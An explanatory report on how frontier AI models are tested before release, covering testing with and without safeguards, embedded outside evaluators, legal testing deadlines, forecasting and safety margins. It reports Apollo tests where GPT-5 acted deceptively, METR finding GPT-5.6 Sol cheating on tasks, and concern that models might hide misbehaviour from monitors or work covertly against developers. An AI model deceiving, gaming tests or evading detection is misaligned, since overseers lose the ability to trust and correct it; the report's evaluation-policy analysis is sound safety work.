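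| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Refuses dangerous requests with safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | Yes | Probably safe to sell through an interface or to publish as weights |
| Not found | No | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Found | Yes | May be safe through a restricted interface, but not as published weights |
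| Found | No | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gave GPT-5 agent tasks and long-form problems. The ordinary version refused every prompt. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse, scored 0.975 out of 1 on a task about designing DNA fragments and 0.579 on a harder variant that included evading the screening of DNA orders. A tester with only the ordinary version would have learned that the refusals worked on those prompts, but not what the model could do without them.

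Refusals can determine whether a model appears to cross a threshold. On one multiple-choice test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, below OpenAI's warning score of 80. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately limited answer as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. That overstates the model's knowledge, because it would surely have got some of those questions wrong. But OpenAI chose to overestimate so that a model could not stay below the warning score by refusing to answer.

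Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not report how well the safeguards worked. Google reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, although customers could remove the safeguards from some versions by training them further on data of their choice. Governments and independent evaluators also tested mainly versions with safeguards, possibly because they could not get versions without them.

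Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so a version without safeguards may not exist unless the company makes one. The helpful-only version of GPT-5 that SecureBio tested was dated 26 July, 13 days after the ordinary version and 12 days before release.

The comparison is less clear for alignment, because training does much to keep a model honest. Apollo found that the ordinary GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4 per cent of test runs and the helpful-only version in 28 per cent. Apollo designed those tests to provoke deception, so neither figure predicts how often customers would see it. The 28 per cent figure still matters to a company whose staff use the helpful-only version in their own work.

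### Evaluators inside the companies

More days with a finished model would not settle every question. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. Under its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, METR estimated that Sol could complete tasks that take a person about 11 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR excluded the runs with cheating, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

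METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a later model appeared to behave much better, METR would have to ask whether it had improved or learned to avoid detection. METR argued that testers could not tell from a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

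METR had already designed an exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies approved which private information METR could publish.

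In September 2026 Anthropic promised that independent evaluators would work inside the company permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and could publish their findings without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same employee-level access that month.

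OpenAI's first agreements, in November, were narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each group will study:

- Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether they have tried to during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice.
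- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and read monitoring records.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

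This access addresses some of the weaknesses in earlier tests. An evaluator who can sample checkpoints during training doesn't have to wait for a near-final model, and may find a fault while the company can still change the training. Apollo can compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real internal work. Transluce can check whether OpenAI's tests measure what the company thinks they measure. If a test is badly designed, that check is more useful than a few extra runs.

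Control over publication varies. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce can likewise report which requests for access OpenAI turned down.

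Rules that let evaluators disclose when a developer refuses to approve their conclusions are better than rules that only give the developer a right of approval. METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

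Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It regards the six weeks as a pilot and plans a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The terms Transluce has published do not let it delay a release.

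## Deadlines for testing in laws and government agreements

Evaluators have to negotiate with companies for time to test a model, but a government can require it. A rule can set a minimum testing period, such as 20 working days, require the company to publish a document or give it to a regulator by release day, or set a threshold so that a certain result blocks the release. A minimum period discourages rushed tests, but a company could still release a model after a terrible result. A document lets others criticize the company's reasoning, though usually after the company has decided. Only a threshold determines in advance what happens after a given result, and few rules include one.

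| Rule or agreement | Required before release | Who sees the results | Who chooses the tests | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | A full risk assessment, with at least 20 working days suggested for most tests | The AI Office, the EU's regulator; sometimes a public summary | The developer, within general standards | The developer must reduce the risk before going ahead |
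| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A published report, by release day | The public | The developer | No automatic block |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public | The developer | No automatic block |
| US federal framework (August 2026) | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Federal agencies | The government, partly in secret | Unpublished |
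| White House Accord (September 2026) | Internal controls and an outside audit, with no deadline | A committee of the company's board | The company and its auditor | The company fixes the problem |

### Europe's 20 working days

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of their most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

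Under the code, evaluation teams inside and outside the company must have enough time to design or adapt a test, fix its bugs, run it and analyse the results. The code gives at least 20 working days as an example of what suits most risks and methods, so a company could argue that a familiar automated test needs only a week. OpenAI, which has signed the code, released Astra a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Apollo had tested the model for three days, well short of the example, but this doesn't prove a breach because other testers may have had longer.

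A signatory must bring in outside evaluators, with two exceptions. It can skip them if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

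The code also sets a deadline for thresholds. For each major risk, a company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain how it will use them to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The company must include these in its safety framework, which it must finalise within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, so the four weeks can end while the model is still in training.

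That comes close to what supporters of fixed thresholds want. But the company sets the tiers, and it can update the framework if it logs the change with a date and reasons and gives the AI Office the new version within five working days. It could move a tier after seeing the model's scores, although the AI Office would find out.

The code's requirements are looser for alignment than for capability. Every signatory must assess the risk that people lose control of a model, along with the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company must define its tiers by what a model can do, but it may choose whether to include how the model tends to behave. A company could therefore comply without setting any limit on how often its model deceives people in tests.

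By release day, the company must give the AI Office a report with its reasons for going ahead, the test results, the scoring and elicitation methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 working days (three weeks) after release, as long as the company provides an interim version explaining its decision straight away. The code is stricter about later updates. If a company changes a model already on the market enough to undermine its earlier safety argument, it must finish a new assessment and report before customers get the new version.

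A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it to an acceptable level before it continues developing, selling or using the model. The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it does not need the AI Office's approval to release. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions. A company that expects these to last months may worry less about its release date than one that needs a permit.

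### California and New York rely on documents

Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day of its release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which few other rules cover.

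The law sets no minimum testing period and no passing score. Large developers write their own frameworks, including the thresholds, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but a company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If the law had applied then, the company could have waited until 22 days after the launch to explain the change. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise only to consider a pause is very hard to breach.

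California left these choices to companies on purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence for later rules. Officials may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own tests and lets public bodies verify the companies' claims.

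The November 2026 review treats several basic choices about applying the law as still open: which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its evaluators. Until someone can check a company's report, publishing it on time is little evidence that it is accurate.

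New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on changes, and the amended law follows California's approach instead. Large developers must publish their frameworks and reports, and must tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The abandoned ban named no test or score, so companies and officials would probably have argued about what "unreasonable" meant. But it would have given the state grounds to act against a company that released a model despite alarming test results, even if the company had published them all.

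### Washington's 30 days

The federal government has no comparable law. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Developers can ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose the trusted partners who will get the model early. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the 30 days come before the release to those partners. The public may therefore have to wait longer.

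Twenty working days are about 28 calendar days, so the European and American figures are nearly the same. But the European figure is a suggested minimum, while the American figure is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the American limit.

The order provides for a threshold, but only to decide which models the framework covers. The director of the National Security Agency sets it using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that crosses it qualifies for government testing, but the order explicitly avoids creating a compulsory licence. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, so a model that is poor at hacking but often deceives its users would not qualify.

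Officials completed the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that, according to people familiar with the matter, the framework covers only closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities and exempts open-weight models from American companies. If the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, open-weight models need testing before release more than closed ones do, because nobody can recall published weights. The exemption matters less while open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

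### Two models withdrawn in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which were already on sale. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July.

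Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the government's decision arbitrary. The government had apparently acted on Amazon's report of a jailbreak, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The danger may still have been real, but Anthropic had no stated standard to test against before launch, and nobody outside the government could check whether the model had failed one.

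OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group on 26 June, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that a White House official told CNBC the government does not approve releases. But industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, and other companies would have good reason to agree after Anthropic lost its models for 19 days.

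Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, pointed out in the legal publication Lawfare in October that the framework was still unpublished (*The Many Open Questions*, Conner 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could stop the UK's AI Security Institute from testing American models before release.

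The government has good reasons to keep its test tasks secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. Those reasons don't apply to the criteria for coverage or to the consequences when a model does badly. Developers need to know both to prepare, and the public needs to know them to judge whether officials treat companies equally. In an article for the center, Conner warns that a president could use the present system to block one company's model and allow a rival's, perhaps because the president's family had invested in the rival. Conner accepts, though, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

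On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the accord. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, a second internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees all of this.

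The accord is broader than the June order because it covers alignment and begins during training. But it contains no testing deadline or threshold and creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Anthropic's proposal to let governments block releases

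Anthropic had proposed a much stronger system in June in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Developers would have to test their models for biological risks, cyber risks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. They would publish summaries of the results and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Penalties would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

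The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, made by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This would spare small companies the cost of complying, but it would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

The government would hold the power to block a release, so an evaluator who found a serious flaw could publish it but not stop the release. The phrase "significant risk" also doesn't specify a test result. If officials decided what counted as significant only after seeing a model's scores, they would face the same temptations as the company's staff, plus political pressure. They could avoid some of this by setting warning scores for each risk beforehand and updating them for each new round of models.

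The James Madison Institute, a think tank, objects that any government will eventually use control over releases as a political tool. It prefers voluntary tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a few weeks before release. The withdrawal in June weakens the institute's objection, because the government blocked two models without a law giving it that control. A statute with published grounds and a right to go to court could limit officials more than the current arrangement does. Just Security pointed out that a president cannot lawfully require a permit without statutory authority, so Congress would have to pass the statute.

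Compulsory tests would also take developers time and money, because staff have to set up secure access, supervise the testers and perhaps move a launch date. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms and a single contact person would reduce the work. For a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research, a delayed launch would probably cost far more than the staff time.

A shortage of evaluators would be harder to solve. Suppose five companies each release six covered models a year, and each model needs a separate 20-day assessment for each of Anthropic's four risks. That makes 120 assessments a year. A team working 240 days a year can do 12, so the country would need ten teams if launches were spread evenly. If half the launches fell within the same 40 working days, it would need 30. With too few teams, a government must either hold up models that may be safe or let some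 through untested. The European code allows the second option when a company searches for an evaluator and can't find one. Anthropic wants governments and industry to fund evaluators and set standards for them, and suggests policymakers could start with lighter rules while the field grows.

Developers also worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size, and that those who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Companies already accept some of the risk voluntarily, which suggests they value outside tests. But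 good alignment evaluations need deeper access, which would give testers more to leak.

### Telling evaluators before training begins

Outside evaluators could do more in the same number of days if they heard about a model earlier. Suppose training takes five months and evaluators then get 20 working days. If they learn of the model only when they receive it, and spend 12 days on contracts, security checks and software, they have eight left for testing. If they hear before training begins, they can finish that work in advance, hire specialists and try their tests on the previous model. They can also recruit people for a laboratory trial, which takes more than a few weeks to organise.

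Early notice would also let outside evaluators finalize their tests before anyone has a score to defend. They could register their questions, scoring rules and thresholds with a regulator while the model is still in training, and keep the questions secret from the developer.

Some requests from alignment evaluators are useful only if the company receives them before training. An evaluator who wants to know when a model began to cheat, and whether training rewarded the cheating, needs checkpoints and records from throughout the run. These are expensive to recreate if the company didn't save them.

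Some rules already provide early notice, but mainly to governments. Signatories to the code must notify the European Commission of a model in development and estimate when they will reach the next risk tier. Their reports must also describe how they plan to develop a model over the following six months and how more advanced models may differ. The American order invites developers to consult the government about unfinished models. The code mentions prompt notice to evaluators only as a step a company must take before it can claim that it found no qualified evaluator.

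Developers could reasonably object that their training plans are commercially sensitive, especially if one evaluator would learn the schedules of several rivals. But an evaluator could do much of its preparation knowing only the expected month of delivery, the tools the model will have, the risks that worry the developer most and the kind of access on offer, so the notice doesn't need to describe the training method. Plans also change, and an evaluator could reserve six weeks for a model that arrives late or never. The developer could pay for the reserved time whether or not it delivers the model, provided the fee doesn't depend on the test results.

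## Testing for capabilities that no model has yet shown

Early notice lets evaluators write tests before a model exists, but they may then be testing for an ability that no model has. A company that develops a blood test for an infection tries it on samples from both infected and healthy people. AI evaluators in this position have the equivalent of only the healthy samples. They can check that today's models fail the test, but not that a dangerous model would pass it. If the tasks are too narrow or the scoring is faulty, a dangerous model might fail too, and its developer would take the result as evidence that the model is safe.

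The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes how developers test for dangerous abilities, says preregistration may sometimes be undesirable because testers often discover an experiment's limitations only when they run it. This argument is strongest for a new test, because its first run on a stronger model is partly a trial of the test. But a company can still decide beforehand that if the test doesn't work, it will act as though the model might have the ability.

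### Working back from a harmful outcome

Testers usually start with a harm and ask what someone would have to do to cause it. For a biological attack, a person would have to plan the work, obtain materials, carry out laboratory steps and avoid detection. Experts then identify the steps that stop most people today, which the forum calls bottlenecks. If the experts think novices lack laboratory skills, testers measure whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory protocol. This test doesn't require a dangerous model or a complete attack. If every route to the harm includes a certain step that the model doesn't help with, the model hasn't made the harm possible.

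That conclusion holds only if the experts have found the right steps. A model that can't devise new biological threats might still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models, one that produces good ideas and one that is better at practical detail, even if each fails the test alone. Experts also disagree about the steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that experts generally consider hands-on laboratory knowledge important, but some think people overstate it as a barrier. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a model might find a route no human expert has considered, because it has learned from such different material.

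Testers also need to cover every kind of help a model could give. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. A low score in one area therefore doesn't show that the model would give little help in another.

Testers can depend less on the experts' list by running an uplift study that simulates a long stretch of the attack with harmless substitutes. The forum considers this the most direct measure of risk, but so expensive that it may suit periodic studies better than individual releases. Simulations can also mislead, because the organisers give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials that real attackers would have to find for themselves. A small trial can miss a real effect, as the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could have done.

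### Simpler skills as an early warning

Testers can look for a precursor to a dangerous capability, a simpler skill they expect to appear first. For example, if a model can't break into one poorly protected computer, they assume it can't take over a company's network. Some current models may already have the simpler skill, so testers can check that their test detects it in those models. They still can't check whether the simpler skill appears before the dangerous one.

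Barnett and Thiergart call this assumption unjustifiable and describe several ways it could fail. The gap between the two skills may be smaller than expected, so a model gains both between tests. The two skills may also appear together because they share a cause. For example, better long-term planning might make a model better at small and large break-ins at once. A breakthrough in training could also let a model skip the expected sequence. Anthropic relies on precursor tests, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes as models grow among the limitations of its assessment.

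The way testers score a task can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time completes the attack in about 11 per cent of attempts, and one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time completes it in about 60 per cent. Testers who count only complete attacks would see a large jump, while those who score each step would see a rise of 15 points. The forum reports that some developers have begun to give partial credit and to split hard tasks into component skills. This gives earlier warning of gradual progress, but it can't help if a new training method improves every step between two tests.

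The objection shows that warnings can fail, but not how often. In Anthropic's hacking tests in 2026, for example, a warning came first. In February, the company saw signs in Claude Opus 4.6 of abilities it had expected to appear later. In April, it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much. A warning of about two months is enough time to restrict a release, but probably not to design new tests and run a long trial.

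### Human experts as a substitute

When no model has yet shown a skill, people who already have it are the closest substitute for checking the test. If experienced virologists fail a virology test, the test is flawed. Experts' scores also suggest where to set the threshold. The forum explains that if a novice using a model performs well below expert level on a key task, testers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains.

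Anthropic divides the scores on its long virology tasks into three ranges. A score below 50 per cent helps to rule out that a model can significantly assist people who have basic technical training. A score above 80 per cent counts as evidence that it can, and a score in between means that more tests are needed. Claude Opus 4.6's best score in five attempts was 79 per cent on one task and 90 per cent on the other.

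A model may become dangerous before it approaches expert level if attempts are cheap and failures have no consequences. The comparison with experts assumes that this can't happen. Suppose a model finds a usable security flaw in only 2 per cent of attempts, far less often than an expert would. If an attacker runs it 200 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 98 per cent. Testers can allow for this by giving the model as many attempts as an attacker could afford.

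The standard also depends on which experts are chosen and the conditions they work under. Specialists who have a week, internet access and a good reason to try will set a higher standard than specialists who have an hour and no tools. If the standard is too high, a dangerous model can fall below it. Once models outperform every available expert, comparing them with people can no longer show how much further a model has to go.

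### How well scores can be forecast

Developers can forecast a model's benchmark score before the model exists. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step method. The first step fits a straight line between the release dates of leading models and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. The second fits an S-shaped curve between those ratings and scores on a particular benchmark. In checks on past data from 38 models, the typical error for leading models was nearly ten percentage points, and some of those checks looked only two months ahead.

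In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the method to predict scores for January 2026. They expected agents with the best available tools and prompts to solve 87 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 66 per cent of the hacking tasks in Cybench. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 81 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, roughly six points below the forecast. On Cybench the model scored about 100 per cent, with 30 attempts allowed at each task. The extra attempts favour the model, but the forecast still looks too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90 per cent on Cybench around December 2026, and their 95 per cent interval for that date began in April 2026.

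The forecasters had warned that their method might be too conservative because it didn't account for models that use more computing power to reason before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale, found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Forecasters can use a shared scale to compare models that no single benchmark could separate, but they can't use it to predict when a new training method will change the trend.

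Forecasts improve once testers have a few results from the new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model explained more than 90 per cent of the variation between models on the benchmarks they shared. The researchers then predicted the scores of 27 newer models, using only data from models released before each one and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

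The last two figures somewhat understate the method's error, because the researchers counted each known score as a prediction with no error. Models in their collection have about 31 published scores on average. If ten of a model's 31 scores are known, ten of the 31 errors are zero, so the median is only the sixth-smallest of the 21 real errors. The figure for one known score is hardly affected. A developer who knew almost nothing about a new model should therefore expect to be wrong by about nine points on a typical benchmark.

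A developer could still use the method on early checkpoints by running five inexpensive tests, predicting the results of the rest, and investigating any result that differs sharply from its prediction. Other researchers forecast what a finished model will do in wider use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, for example, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict whether rare outputs, such as help with dangerous chemistry, will appear when a model receives up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

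### A predicted score is not a predicted danger

A company that correctly predicts its next model will score 85 per cent on a biology benchmark still doesn't know whether the model will help anybody make a weapon. That depends on whether the benchmark covers the steps where attackers get stuck, whether people can act on the model's answers, and who will have access to it. The forum says nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world abilities.

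Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that higher benchmark scores don't always mean a model helps experts more. The model did better than Claude Opus 4.5 across a range of biology tasks. But in a trial that measured how much it helped experts write a laboratory protocol, it was slightly less useful than its predecessor, and the experts who used it made slightly more critical errors. The difference was small and may have been chance. Still, anyone relying on a forecast of the benchmark scores would have expected the new model to be more useful in the trial.

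Forecasts are also least reliable for the unusual models that matter most for safety. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method works because a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. A model with one exceptional skill, perhaps from training on a large biological dataset, breaks that pattern. Its general scores would be a poor predictor of that skill, so testers would have to measure it directly.

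Even an accurate forecasting method can give a wide range of dates for when models will gain some abilities. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on a set of AI research tasks around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A range of nearly eight years is too wide for a company to schedule its tests by, but the company could plan to have them ready by the early end of the range.

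### Safety margins and the date of the last test

A model may improve between its last full test and its release, so the threshold has to be below the dangerous level. How far below depends on how fast the ability grows and how much time passes between the test and the release.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, and that the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months. If the company runs its last full test three months before release, that length can grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, before release. A model that could complete 60-hour tasks at the test would complete 100-hour tasks by release. The test's threshold must therefore be about 60 hours.

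| Last full test before release | Time for the ability to double | Growth before release | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4 months | 1.04 times | 96 hours |
| 3 months | 4 months | 1.7 times | 60 hours |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2.8 times | 35 hours |
| 3 months | 2 months | 2.8 times | 35 hours |

Testing later thus helps keep the margin small. A company can repeat its automated tests within days of release, but not a long trial with human participants. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its expert trials on an earlier checkpoint and used automated tests to check that the final model had similar abilities. It also tested several checkpoints and used the highest score any of them reached, because some were better at biology and others at hacking or AI research. This guards against choosing an unusually weak checkpoint but doesn't account for later improvement.

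The calculation works only on a scale where doubling has a clear meaning, such as the length of a task. A percentage score doesn't qualify, because a model that scores 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test may be nowhere near 60 per cent of the way to a dangerous ability. The growth rate is also uncertain. Estimates usually come from comparing one released model with the next, but a single model may improve much faster or slower during its last months of training. Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin because nobody could predict how large it should be.

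### Better elicitation after release

Users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so the forum recommends leaving a margin for these improvements or treating test results as valid only for a limited time.

In the example, suppose that users find methods after release that let the model complete tasks that are 50% longer. The length of task it can complete has then grown about 2.5 times since the test, and the threshold falls to 40 hours. Measurement error can lower it further. The top of METR's range for the length of tasks GPT-5 could complete was twice its best estimate. A company that allowed for the same uncertainty would need a threshold of about 20 hours. If task length doubled every four months, models would reach 20 hours roughly nine months before they reached 100, so the company might be paying for safeguards nine months early.

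Gains from elicitation vary widely. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one common type. With new software around it, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them after several attempts, Barnett and Thiergart report. Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up, while the best public set-up for the same model solved 62 per cent. Careful prompting had less left to gain with Claude Opus 4.6 on that benchmark. When Anthropic changed the prompt, the score rose only from 80.8 to 81.4 per cent. But on one AI research task, an experimental set-up more than doubled the same model's performance.

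Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. For misuse, they accept a less demanding standard, since testers only have to find what attackers could find. Testers have an advantage over attackers because they can use versions of the model that don't refuse and train them further for the task, but they lose most of that advantage if the company publishes the weights or somebody steals them. A model that acts against its developer may use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out, and those abilities aren't limited by an attacker's resources. A safety margin based on human attackers therefore gives less assurance about a misaligned model.

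Testers can also overestimate a model if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they use to measure it. The UK institute uses separate tasks for each. It also treats outside advances, such as new software for running agents, as a reason to retest a released model. Before release, a developer could set an expiry date for each result and commit to repeating the test or strengthening the safeguards once that date passes.

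### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them or rules anything out. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored only about 5 per cent. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026, so even a model twice as capable could score at most 2.4 points higher.

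A safety test with the same history as FrontierMath, a math benchmark, would have ruled out a danger for every leading model in July 2025 but for none of the best ones 14 months later. Tests of precursor skills are especially likely to stop ruling out a danger in this way, because testers deliberately make them easier than the dangerous task itself.

Anthropic calls such tests rule-out tests. When a model passes one, the company learns only that it can no longer rely on that test as evidence of safety. Rule-in tests are harder and require consistent success. With only rule-out tests, a company can therefore go from judging a model safe to not knowing whether it is, but can't establish that the model is dangerous.

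By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for the more advanced biological threshold. Its scores had also roughly reached the level at which short tests could no longer rule out that it could automate AI research. Anthropic called all its hacking tests saturated, although the model scored only 66 per cent on one of them, CyberGym. Whether a test is saturated is partly a judgement, and a company could also fix the criterion in advance, for example by retiring any test on which a model scores above 90 per cent.

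Writing a replacement test takes time, so a developer would do better to start before the old one fails. It could commission a harder test as soon as a model gets halfway to the warning score. Testers can keep a test useful for longer by including tasks of widely varying difficulty, some beyond any current model. But they must be able to check answers to the hardest tasks, and if no expert can do a task, nobody can confirm that it is possible.

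### When staff can no longer rule out a danger

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged that ASL-3 safeguards weren't necessary but might soon be. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them then. In May 2025, it launched its next model, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3 as a precaution.

The safeguards against misuse were limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate AI systems checked requests and answers for material on these weapons and blocked what they classified as dangerous. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy files as large as the weights. The company kept the option of relaxing the safeguards if later tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was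 below the threshold.

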